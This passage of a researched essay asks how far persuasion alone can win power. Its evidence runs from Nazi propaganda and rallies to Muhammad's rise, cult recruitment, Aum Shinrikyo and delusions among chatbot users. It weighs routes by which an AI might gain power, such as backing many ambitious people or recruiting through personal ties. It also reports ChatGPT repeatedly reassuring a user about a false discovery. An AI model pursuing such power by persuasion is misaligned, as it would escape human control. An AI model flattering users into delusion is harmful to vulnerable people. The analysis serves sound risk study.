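But their figures also contain a problem for Mercier. In towns where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, people born in the 1930s were still 4.3 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Each additional 10% of the vote for those parties added about 4 points to the gap. A local tradition of anti-Semitism therefore made indoctrination much more effective, but even without one, the regime more than doubled the usual share of committed anti-Semites. (The zero is not quite clean, since the calculation also treats towns where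 no anti-Semitic candidate stood as having no such votes.)

Mercier could reply that the children were properly checking what they were told. A child has good reason to trust teachers, who are right about arithmetic and geography, and a German child in 1938 had few facts of her own to check what they said about Jews. She may also have had nothing to lose by believing it, and Mercier accepts that people adopt false beliefs more easily when the beliefs don't affect their own lives. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes that if vigilance works by comparing sources, someone who controls all of them can defeat it, at least with the young.

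Evidence from China suggests that the effect extends to high school students. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new school textbooks in different provinces in different years, so students close in age learned from different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues later surveyed students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Those who had used the new books in high school viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether the books changed their behaviour was mixed.

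### Propaganda that convinces nobody

Governments also spend heavily on propaganda that their citizens find ridiculous. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen described how Syrians under President Hafez al-Assad had to repeat absurd praise of him, such as the claim that he was the country's "premier pharmacist". Few believed it, but she argues that the regime didn't need them to, because people who recited such claims in public showed one another that they would obey.

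Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) offers a related explanation. Only a government with a great deal of money and control can put the same message in every classroom and newspaper and make people sit through it. So even a citizen who believes none of the content learns that the government is strong and dangerous to oppose. Huang tested this with a survey of Chinese university students. Students with more exposure to compulsory political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the government could keep order and less willing to take part in dissent.

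That survey compared students who may have differed in other ways. But Huang later ran a survey experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), with results in the same direction. Crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

Small measured effects on attitudes therefore don't show that such propaganda failed, because it may still have helped to keep the government in power. But it is a poor way to gain power, because the signal is believable only if the sender really has the police and the money. It might also stop working if propaganda became cheap to produce, since sending many messages would then be weak evidence of the sender's strength.

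### Censorship and the demand for news

A persuader may not need complete control of the media if the audience does not look for other sources. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) tested this in a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving a random group of them free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

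Some of the students also received several months of encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with small prizes for answers found in foreign news reports. They began to read foreign news and continued after the quizzes stopped. Their knowledge and opinions changed substantially. For example, they trusted the Chinese government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. So outside information could influence the students, but most had underrated it or never got into the habit of looking for it.

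The experiment therefore suggests that new information could change educated adults' minds, by far more than a campaign leaflet does. But offering it to them had almost no effect, and students who had read the news passed on only a little of it to their roommates. An outsider who wants to persuade a population has the same difficulty as a foreign newspaper in getting people to read its message and pass it on, while a government can have its message taught in schools.

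### Which came first, the media or the power?

Control of the media may make persuasion much more effective, but in most of these cases the group that controlled the media had gained power first. The Nazis became the largest party in parliament while the radio was against them, and they gained control of it only after Hitler was appointed chancellor. They took over the schools later, and the children born in the 1930s were too young to have voted for Hitler. Broadcasting and schooling can therefore help explain how the regime kept and used its power, but not how it gained that power. The Chinese Communist Party likewise won a civil war before it wrote the textbooks.

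Rwanda is a partial exception. RTLM went on air in July 1993, nine months before extremists seized the government, but its founders were political insiders. They belonged to the same political movement as the people who carried out the coup, and one of them had run the agency that regulated the mass media. The president was among the station's strongest backers until his assassination.

Silvio Berlusconi is the clearest case of someone who gained control of major media before winning office. He built Italy's largest private television network in the 1980s and became prime minister in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) shows that people in areas that received his channels earlier were more likely to vote for him, even though the channels had shown almost nothing but entertainment in those years. However, his party won about 21% of the vote,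 and he needed allies to form a government. He had also needed help from politicians to build the network. When judges tried to shut down his national broadcasts in 1984, the prime minister, Bettino Craxi, issued a decree to keep them on air.

The objection's first premise looks weaker after these cases than it did after the election trials, because a persuader who controls what people hear for years can change beliefs on a scale no campaign has matched. The cases give much less support to the idea that an outsider could gain such control through persuasion. Governments mostly had this control because they could already license, censor and compel. Private broadcasters who reached millions without those powers gained a few points of the vote, or needed politicians' help. An AI's situation could be different if people came to rely on chatbots for information before anyone thought of the AI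 as a contender for power.

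## Did the most successful demagogues win power by persuasion?

The usual counterexamples to the claim that skilled humans persuade few people are men who started with no office or newspaper and came to rule a country. The bloggers nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander argued about what such men imply for AI. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, but doubted that one could far surpass the best cult leaders and start a "super-cult" that attracts even people who normally avoid cults.

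Alexander first replies that, without evidence of a limit, he sees no reason to think persuasive ability stops at the highest level anyone has yet observed. He compares this to temperature. Someone in ancient Athens might have concluded from the local winters that nothing gets much colder than 40°F. The real limit is about 500 degrees lower, and people found it only through careful experiment and theory.

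He also puts Hitler a level above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of 55 people and later became dictator of Germany, "100% with social skills". He puts Muhammad above Hitler, since Muhammad was a merchant who started by converting his own family and died as ruler of Arabia. He concludes that the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad.

The point about temperature counts against the view that the best humans mark an exact limit, but a sceptic can make the weaker claim that beyond a certain point more skill brings little more success. Alexander's ranking matters more for human-level AI, because if the most able humans can talk their way to power from nothing, an AI that equalled them might do so too. However, he ranks these men by what they achieved, which reflects their persuasive skill only if they achieved it by persuasion.

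### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

In March 1927 Bavaria lifted a ban on Hitler speaking in public. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, and his party grew from a fringe group into the largest party in Germany. The table gives its results in the national parliamentary elections of those years. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) reports shares of all eligible voters, which are lower than the more familiar shares of votes cast because many people did not vote.

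| Election | Share of votes cast | Share of eligible voters |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 3% | 2% |
| September 1930 | 18% | 15% |
| July 1932 | 37% | 31% |
| November 1932 | 33% | 27% |
| March 1933 | 44% | 39% |

Many historians have credited Hitler's speeches for this rise. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested the idea by comparing places he visited with places he did not. A simple comparison would mislead, because he preferred large towns, close races and, from 1932, places near an airfield. For each election, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and towns. They then paired each visited place with an unvisited one he had been about equally likely to visit, and compared how the vote in each had changed since the previous election.

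Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains, the estimate was negative. Before the 1930 election, his appearances seem to have reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points, mainly at the Communists' expense. Selb and Munzert link this drop to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, which would make it an effect of threats rather than oratory.

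Hitler's speeches did help him in the presidential runoff of April 1932, when he hired a plane and spoke 21 times across the country. According to IFLScience, he gained one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, but he still lost to President Paul von Hindenburg by 53% to 37%. The conditions were unusually favourable. Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, so Hitler had almost no opposition on the platform and people voted within days of hearing him. If they had voted later, the gain might have faded as quickly as Rick Perry's did in Texas.

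The study is strong evidence that Hitler's rallies did not win over the towns where he held them, but it tells us less about his overall persuasive ability because it can detect only differences between places. If his speeches made him famous and his fame won votes everywhere, visited and unvisited towns would have gained alike, and the estimated effect would be zero. Selb and Munzert think such spillovers were limited, because the radio and most newspapers were hostile to him and few people read the party's own national paper. Their argument is reasonable for favourable coverage, but hostile coverage can also make a politician well known.

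Evidence from Hamburg suggests that some Nazi propaganda won votes. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) used police records to trace the routes of Nazi marches through the city in 1932 and compared results in 622 voting precincts. The party's share rose by nearly two percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed areas. But the marches reduced support for the party where it was already weak.

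They also found that the effect spread to neighbourhoods the marchers never entered. They used the timing of deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which neighbourhoods had a lot of contact with each other, assuming that political opinions spread between people who are close enough to infect one another. They estimate that this indirect influence was up to half of the total effect and lasted at least a year. However, the timing of flu deaths is a very indirect measure of friendship, the paper is still a draft, and it covers only one city. If the finding is right, studies that compare exposed places with unexposed ones will tend to underestimate the effect of propaganda. Even so, two points is a small part of the party's rise from 3% to 37%.

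### Why voters turned to the Nazis

German output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. In most democracies, voters would desert the governing parties after such a collapse, and Germany's democracy was too young for many Germans to feel loyal to it. King and colleagues argue that Germans voted much as hard-pressed voters do anywhere, although the consequences were extraordinary.

Their evidence is that different groups voted differently. Because the ballot was secret, they had to infer how each occupation voted from the results and census figures of 681 districts, so their estimates are uncertain. They find that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists, while the Nazis did unusually well among people who had become poorer but were in little danger of losing a job, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and relatives helping in a family business. About 44% of Protestants supported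 the Nazis but only 16% of Catholics, whose Church gave them reasons, some of them economic, to stay with the Catholic Centre Party.

If Hitler could win over almost anyone who heard him, his appeal probably would not have followed people's economic interests and religion so closely. But King and colleagues explain who moved to the Nazis better than they explain why so many people chose them over other parties opposed to the republic. The German National People's Party was also nationalist and hostile to democracy. From 1928 its leader was Alfred Hugenberg, a notoriously dull speaker who owned a large newspaper group and the country's biggest film company. Its vote fell from 14% in 1928 to about 6% in July 1932. The depression and Hugenberg's media empire were clearly not enough to make his party grow, so the Nazis must have been doing something that he was not.

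Alexander similarly argues that racism and discontent have existed everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler. However, an economic collapse on this scale in a new democracy is much rarer than discontent. In 1928 Hitler was already an experienced speaker with a national party, and he had been free to speak in Bavaria for over a year, yet 97% of voters chose other parties. His oratory can't have improved enough in two years to multiply his vote by seven. The biggest changes were in the economy and the size of his organisation.

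### Winning over members

Hitler's speaking did win him control of the Nazi Party. In the summer of 1921, when other leaders were discussing a merger he opposed, he resigned and came back only after they gave him almost dictatorial powers. They gave in because he drew the crowds and the party could not do without him. The party had only a few thousand members then, so this is good evidence of his power over a small movement, and it supports at least part of Alexander's account.

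By January 1933 the Nazi Party had about 850,000 members, roughly one in fifty eligible voters. They paid dues, ran more than a thousand local branches and campaigned among people they knew. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) studied how the party recruited these members. The researchers used 1920s directories from 229 towns and cities to count 22,127 clubs and associations, then matched the towns with a sample of party membership cards. About 45% of the clubs were for sport, gymnastics, singing or animal breeding, and the count excluded political and religious groups.

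From 1925 to January 1933, people joined the Nazi Party at a 27% higher rate in towns with an above-median number of clubs per head than in towns below the median. After adjusting for town size and the shares of Catholics and workers, Satyanath and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in clubs per head meant at least 15% faster recruitment. The effect was greatest in the years when the party had few members. It did not appear in the German states with more stable governments.

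Towns with many clubs might have differed in some other way that favoured the Nazis. To check this, Satyanath and colleagues looked at the clubs' origins. Many dated from the time of the 1848 revolution, whose supporters wanted free speech and a parliament. Towns that had many clubs in the 1860s still had many in the 1920s, and the Nazis recruited faster there. People are unlikely to have founded choirs in 1850 out of sympathy with an ideology that did not yet exist, so this makes the clubs themselves a more plausible cause.

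Individual cases show how the Nazis recruited through personal ties. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and a white-collar employees' association. He joined the Nazi party in 1929 and used his standing in the clubs to bring in many others. Another man had thought of the Nazis as a gang of criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. The party's regional leader in Hanover told his branches to look into each member's relatives and colleagues and assign canvassing accordingly.

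Ordinary members therefore did much of the persuading, one acquaintance at a time, as local recruiters seem to have done in Rwanda. Selb and Munzert could not test whether Hitler's speeches led such members to join soon afterwards, because the surviving samples of membership cards are too small. Over the longer periods between elections, the party's local organisation grew about as much in places he had not visited as in places he had.

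### Appointed without a majority

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. In November 1932 they lost about two million votes, and according to Caprettini and colleagues, many observers thought by December that they would never come to power. Hindenburg had already refused once to make Hitler chancellor, but he appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933 after a small group of conservatives around former chancellor Franz von Papen persuaded him to do so.

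The conservatives lacked popular support and Hitler had a great deal of it, so they offered him the chancellorship in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Hitler had not captivated Papen, who became vice-chancellor and expected to be in control. In this report's terms, the arrangement was mostly trade, and the conservatives misjudged it disastrously. Hitler contributed by holding out for the top post when some in his party would have settled for less.

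The threat of force also improved Hitler's bargaining position. Satyanath and colleagues cite an army war game suggesting that the party's paramilitary force, the SA, had a good chance of defeating the regular army, which the Versailles Treaty limited to 100,000 men. This helped convince the army's leaders that they could not suppress the Nazis and had to seek a compromise.

Once in office, Hitler used the police against his opponents. In March 1933 he needed a two-thirds majority in parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament's consent. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers crowded the building. The Centre Party could still have voted no, but it voted for the act after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the Catholic Church.

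Bargaining, bluffing and making false promises are also social skills, as Alexander could point out, and on that broad definition Hitler's career remains a frightening example of what they can achieve. But his career doesn't contradict the evidence on mass persuasion, because the decisive steps involved a few politicians and a great deal of intimidation. His voters mattered because they made him worth bargaining with, and he would have had far fewer of them without the depression, which he did nothing to cause.

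### Muhammad's alliances and conquests

Most surviving accounts of Muhammad's life date from a century or more after his death, so its details are less certain than those of Hitler's. In the broad outline given by standard histories, such as W. Montgomery Watt's *Muhammad at Medina* (1956) and Fred Donner's *The Early Islamic Conquests* (1981), he gained a small, committed following by preaching and a large one mainly by politics and war.

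Muhammad began to preach in Mecca in about 610, and after twelve years he probably had no more than a few hundred followers. In 622, converts in Medina invited him there. The oasis town's clans had recently fought a civil war and needed an outsider to settle their disputes. An agreement later called the Constitution of Medina joined the clans, including Jewish ones, in an alliance with him as arbitrator. Alexander describes this as converting a city, but many of its people had practical reasons to accept his authority whatever they thought of his message.

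From Medina, Muhammad's followers raided Meccan caravans and fought several battles. He made alliances with nearby tribes, some through marriage. He expelled two of Medina's Jewish tribes and had the men of a third killed. In 630 he marched on Mecca with an army that tradition puts at 10,000 men, and the city surrendered almost without a fight. He then gave large gifts of camels to some of its leaders, who had been his enemies. Tribes from across Arabia sent delegations to submit to him, and chiefs usually made the decision for their whole tribe.

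Many of these tribes broke away when Muhammad died in 632. Some refused to keep paying tax to Medina, while others followed prophets of their own, and his successor, Abu Bakr, had to subdue them by force. Their allegiance seems to have been largely a political agreement with a powerful man. The few hundred early converts, by contrast, had left their homes and fought for him when he was weak, and several later led the new state. Donner also thinks the religion itself mattered a great deal, because it gave quarrelling tribes a reason to obey a common authority.

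Alexander's account also includes the conquest of the Middle East, which took place after Muhammad's death. The Byzantine and Persian empires had just exhausted each other in a quarter-century war, and Arab armies defeated them both. Most people in the conquered lands kept their old religions for generations.

In *Conversion to Islam in the Medieval Period* (1979), the historian Richard Bulliet estimated that fewer than one Iranian in ten was Muslim in 750, about a century after the conquest, and that Muslims became a majority only during the ninth century. Conversion took longer still in Egypt and Syria. Medieval biographical dictionaries often list a man's ancestors, and in Iranian families the names usually change from Persian to Muslim ones. Bulliet took the first Muslim name as a sign of when the family converted. The true pace may have been even slower, because the dictionaries mostly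 cover educated townspeople whose families eventually converted.

These converts lived under Muslim rulers who taxed other religions more heavily and favoured Muslims for many positions, so preaching alone did not cause even this slow change. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* claims that religions generally grow mostly through births and conquest, because adults already hold beliefs that resist replacement. The post offers little evidence for this, but early Islam outside Arabia fits the claim well. Nearly all of today's Muslims, who make up a fifth of the world's population, were born into Muslim families, so they should not be counted as people Muhammad persuaded.

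### Does persuasion have a low skill ceiling?

If circumstances account for so much of these careers, perhaps people can't get very good at persuasion. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has argued for this view using the idea of a skill ceiling, the point beyond which more skill doesn't improve results. The ceiling is low in noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play perfectly, and high in chess, where a small group of players reliably beats everyone else. He thinks high ceilings mostly occur in activities with clear rules, little noise and an objective measure of success. Persuasion has none of these, and the people being persuaded adapt and resist.

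He also points out that famous politicians have usually risen to power only once or twice, and not in a series of different political systems. A great chess player can beat new opponents in any country. If political genius were a similar skill, we might expect some politicians to succeed wherever they went. Instead, most of their careers look like cases of being the right person at the right moment. He says that success in sales, beyond a fairly low level of competence, depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to.

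The argument from politicians' careers is weaker than it looks, because politicians hardly ever try to repeat their success in another country. A successful politician tends to stay in office, and one who loses it seldom has the citizenship, language or contacts to start again abroad. We would see few repeated successes even if the skill were real and could be used anywhere.

One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel cites Lyndon Johnson, the American president from 1963 to 1969, as an example of extraordinary political talent. Robert Caro's biography describes how Johnson gained influence in his college, an association of congressional staff, the House of Representatives and the Senate, where he became his party's leader before the end of his first term. Johnson has a better record than Hitler of repeating his success. But he did so within one country, and not only by persuasion. He also traded favours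 and made threats, and he reached the Senate after winning a 1948 primary by 87 votes, some of which were almost certainly fraudulent.

Johnson's career also fits another reply, that persuasion has a low ceiling with mass audiences but not with individuals. He was famous for his effect on senators in person but was much less impressive on television. A speech has to suit everyone who hears it, so once a campaign knows roughly what the public wants, there may be little left to improve. In a private conversation, the persuader can find out what one person wants and fears, notice where those wishes conflict, and change course when an argument fails. One participant in the discussion imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with you and keeps bringing up, unprompted, the things you already believe are important.

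This view seems more plausible, and it fits what we know of the Nazis. Hitler's rallies changed few votes, while party members recruited well among their friends. But Johnson could reward and punish senators, and the Nazi recruiters had years of friendship with the people they recruited. Neither case shows how much conversation alone can persuade a stranger.

A low limit on what each individual persuader can achieve would also not rule out more effective mass persuasion. People differ in whom they find convincing, so a salesman who fails with one customer may succeed with the next. Someone who could imitate whichever good persuader suited each listener would win over more people than any one of those persuaders, without outperforming the best human in any single conversation. They would have to choose the right approach for each person, and they still could not win over people whom nobody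 could convince.

### Counting the failures

We know about Hitler and Muhammad because they succeeded, whatever their methods were. Looking only at successes can make a method seem far more reliable than it is. To learn whether persuasive talent makes a rise to power likely, we would need to know how many people with similar talent tried and failed.

Suppose that 1,000 gifted speakers try to take over their countries and five succeed, while five of the 100,000 ordinary speakers who try also succeed. The gifted speakers are then a hundred times more likely to succeed and make up half of the winners, but 995 of them fail. Someone who read only the biographies of the ten winners could not tell whether a gifted speaker's chance was one in two or one in 200.

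Nobody has a complete list of failed demagogues, but some are easy to name. Most of Father Coughlin's radio audience ignored his choice for president. Oswald Mosley had been a government minister and was one of the best speakers in Britain when he founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932. For a time he had the support of the *Daily Mail*, one of the country's most popular newspapers, but his party never won a seat in parliament. Britain had a milder depression than Germany and an electoral system that puts small parties at a disadvantage.

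Arabia allows a closer comparison, because several other people there claimed to be prophets at about the same time as Muhammad. One of them, Musaylima, had a large following in central Arabia until he died fighting Abu Bakr's army. The number of claimants suggests that conditions in Arabia favoured new prophets, which makes any one man's genius a smaller part of the explanation. But only Muhammad's movement survived, and his skill may help explain why, along with his head start and better army.

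The famous cases show that a person without money or office can gain power through social skill, but not that an AI with the same skill probably would. A small chance could still be worth taking for an AI that could make many attempts, for instance by backing several ambitious people at once. If each attempt had one chance in 200 and they were independent, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. But if success depends mainly on an economic depression or a failing state, the attempts are not independent, and in a stable country all 200 might fail.

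## How many people do cult leaders convert, and how?

Cult founders have got followers to give up their careers, savings and families, which is far more than the few minutes a voter gives a politician on election day. One of these founders, L. Ron Hubbard, was nostalgebraist's rough upper limit for human persuasion. A cult here means a small religious movement that demands a great deal of its members and whose beliefs strike most people as strange. (Sociologists prefer "new religious movement", because "cult" has become an insult.) Cults are a good place to look for a reliable technique for taking over minds, if anyone has one. Studies of their recruitment find that they fail with nearly everyone they approach and get extraordinary commitment from a few of the rest.

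### From a weekend workshop to full membership

The best evidence comes from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. His followers believed he was the Messiah. In the 1970s his young Western converts, known as Moonies, worked long hours selling flowers in the street and married partners he had chosen for them. Many parents thought the church had brainwashed their children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and lock them up until they gave up their faith.

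The sociologist Eileen Barker investigated the charge for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more. She also tracked over 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979 (Barker 2011, *Stepping out of the ivory tower*). Of those who went to a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later, according to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of her book.

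Most people who met the church never got as far as a workshop. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reports from the same research that fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. If these figures describe the same group of recruits, the 40 lasting members came from more than 8,000 visitors. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern among 104 potential converts in the United States, of whom 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined (*Psychological induction into the large-group*, 1980).

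Barker's main argument against the brainwashing explanation is that nine in ten people who attended the workshops did not join, and most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years. She found no evidence that the church kidnapped or confined recruits, or kept them from sleeping. Members were mostly middle-class people in their twenties, often from happy families. British members had more in common with a British control group than with members from other countries.

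The church did manipulate its guests. Sexton describes how members never left guests alone, smothered them with affection and withheld important facts about the church. In America, 18% of members said they had joined without realising that the organisation was Moon's. Barker concluded that joining was considerably closer to a rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing, which is compatible with a lot of pressure and deceit.

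Barker's figures show that the workshops could not convert just anyone. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the workshops overpowered a susceptible minority, because a method that overpowered one person in ten would produce the same numbers. Barker looked for signs that the people who joined were unusually suggestible and found nothing striking, but questionnaires may have missed whatever made these people more likely to join.

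Some critics of the church add that 4% is a high success rate, given how much the church asked of people. It got one workshop guest in 25 to work for it full-time for two years, whereas late campaign contact may win over only one voter in 800. But the guests had agreed to spend a weekend with a religious group, and there was no control group to show how many would have joined some other movement anyway.

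Fame did not help the church much. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) reports a survey from the late 1970s of about 1,000 Americans aged roughly 27 to 39. All but 3% had heard of Moon, but only 1% admired him. More people said they did not admire Moon than said so of anyone else on the list except the murderer Charles Manson. People also vastly overestimated the size of the movement. Students in British Columbia told Barker that the province had hundreds of Moonies, but after searching for two days she found that there were only four. She thinks the total in the West never exceeded a few thousand.

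### Friendship before belief

Lofland and Stark observed the church's first American followers in 1962 and 1963, when there were only about 20, for *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). A Korean missionary, Young Oon Kim, had arrived in Oregon in 1959. She tried lectures and press releases, then radio spots and public meetings after the group moved to San Francisco, but Iannaccone says that none of this converted anyone. Her first three converts were young housewives who lived next door to one another, and she met them because she was renting a room from one of them. Some of their husbands joined next, followed by the husbands' friends from work.

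Lofland and Stark describe conversion as a funnel with seven conditions, each of which reduces the number of possible recruits:

1. The person feels lasting, acute tension between life as it is and as it should be.
2. He tends to see problems in religious terms.
3. He thinks of himself as a religious seeker.
4. He meets the group at a turning point in his life, such as a move or the end of a job.
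5. He forms a close bond with a member, or already has one.
6. He has few ties outside the group, or those ties weaken.
7. He spends a great deal of time with members.

The first three conditions describe the person before he meets the group. The last separates people who only say they believe from those who devote their lives to the cause. One early convert, whom the paper calls Bertha, had religious visions and told several ministers about them, but most advised her to see a psychiatrist. She was unhappily married and certain that God had an important task for her. She had also moved to the hamlet where the group was about to form, and she became friends with two of the neighbours who joined.

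Full belief usually came late in this process. Some people were very interested in the church's teachings and spent a lot of time with its members but never joined. Nearly all of them had close friends or relatives who disapproved. Galanter's workshop study also found that those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late in the programme.

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge's *Networks of Faith* (1980) compared the ways Mormon missionaries in Washington State first met people. Calling at strangers' doors led to about one conversion per 1,000 attempts. When the first meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half of the people converted. Friendship did not cause all of this difference, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house may already be thinking of joining. But even if that explains most of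 the difference, the remaining advantage over calling at strangers' doors could be very large.

The seven conditions have held up less well than the general finding about friendship. Lofland and Stark had complete information on only 15 converts, who may have remembered their old lives as unhappier than they were. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on an American Buddhist movement and doubted that most of the conditions were necessary. They kept only close bonds with members and intensive contact with them.

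Friendship does not always come first, however. Balch and Taylor (1977) joined a UFO cult to study it. Its leaders were a couple who called themselves Bo and Peep. Recruits usually decided to leave home and join after less than six hours' contact with the leaders or their followers. Balch and Taylor reject the charge of mind control. They say the recruits were already seekers, used to moving between unconventional spiritual ideas, so the leaders did not have to create the wish to believe. The group later took the name Heaven's Gate, and 39 of its members killed themselves in 1997.

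Cutting members off from outsiders makes them easier to control, but it also leaves them with fewer friends to recruit. An extreme case was the People's Temple, whose leader, Jim Jones, moved his followers to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. In November 1978 he and more than 900 of them died, most by drinking poison. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that nearly 300 were under 17 and that several people had been shot while trying to escape. The number of deaths greatly overstates how many people Jones had persuaded to die, because it includes babies and people threatened with guns. But the community had rehearsed the suicide several times, and some of the adults seem to have taken part willingly.

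### How fast do new religions grow?

A religion can convert very few people each year and still become enormous if it keeps growing long enough. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and calculated how fast their number must have grown to make them a majority in the Roman Empire three centuries later. He got about 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year, which gives nearly 34 million Christians by 350. He argued that such growth needed no miracles or mass conversions, because the Mormons had grown by an average of 43% a decade over the previous century.

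At 40% a decade, the time needed to grow from 1,000 people to a million is

10 × ln(1,000)/ln(1.4) ≈ 205 years.

In the first year, the 1,000 members need to add only 34 people, including their own children. Stark calculated his rate for Christianity from an assumed starting point, and nobody counted Christians at the time. The Mormon figures are firmer, but they too include births, and they also include people who no longer attend. Mormon growth has since slowed to less than 20% a decade.

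Small groups sometimes grow much faster, but seldom for long. The Unification Church's American following rose from about 20 in mid-1963 to more than 150 by the end of 1964. At that pace it would have reached a million in 1971, but Barker thinks the movement had only a couple of hundred or so Western converts at the end of the 1960s. A group can grow quickly while it is recruiting its first members' friends, then stall when it has to approach strangers. The Mormon rate would be far too slow for an AI trying to build a mass movement by conversion, so the AI would need a way to sustain rapid early growth.

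### What Aum Shinrikyo did with its followers

A cult with scientists and money can do great damage without becoming a mass movement. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, started the group that became Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and more than 1,000 of them had given up their property and moved into its communes. It also had many followers in Russia. The group got a great deal of money from members' donations and a chain of computer shops, and its recruits included chemists, doctors and engineers from good universities.

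Aum failed at mass persuasion. Asahara and 24 followers ran for the lower house of Japan's parliament in 1990, and all of them lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes.

His closest followers, however, were willing to kill for him. Some had already murdered a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989. Aum later tried to make biological weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, but its attacks with them are not known to have killed anyone. Its attacks with the nerve gas sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and killed at least 13 and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

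Former US navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 report on the group's weapons programmes. They concluded that Aum's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund the programmes, but distorted the work and the group's judgement of its progress. Asahara's followers were loyal enough to attempt almost anything, but people who treat their leader as infallible will struggle to tell him that his plan isn't working.

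Aum also kept its secrets for longer because the police were slow to act against a registered religion. In early 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of its sites, and the group destroyed most of its sarin. It then hurriedly made more for the subway attack, which it hoped would delay a police raid, but the police raided it two days after the attack. The state survived easily and eventually executed Asahara and 12 of his followers.

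Aum is therefore good evidence that one person can get highly educated people to commit murder, and that an organisation of about a thousand devoted people can hide a weapons programme for years, but it gives little reason to think such a group can take over a country. Aum's members had little power outside their own organisation, so the case does not show whether a small number of followers could do more from inside a government or an AI company.

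### Delusion and attachment among chatbot users

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed strange beliefs or intense attachments during long conversations with chatbots. One was Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. At its urging, he wrote to government agencies to warn them that his discovery threatened internet security.

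Such stories can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first estimates in October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
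| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change a lot as its methods improved, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI also makes the product that the estimates are about.

Even if the estimates are accurate, they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. According to the World Health Organization, about 0.4% of adults have schizophrenia. If they used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, more than 3 million of its users would already have the illness, and some of them would show signs of it in any given week. An estimate of 560,000 is therefore equally compatible with ChatGPT having caused no cases of psychosis and with it having caused tens of thousands.

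Clinical evidence is only beginning to appear. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The records may miss cases, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots or record the answers. In the United States, Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also gone without sleep and was taking stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The chatbot may have helped trigger her psychosis, or it may only have influenced what her delusion was about.

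A randomised trial would be better evidence, but the best-known one doesn't establish whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to talk to it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

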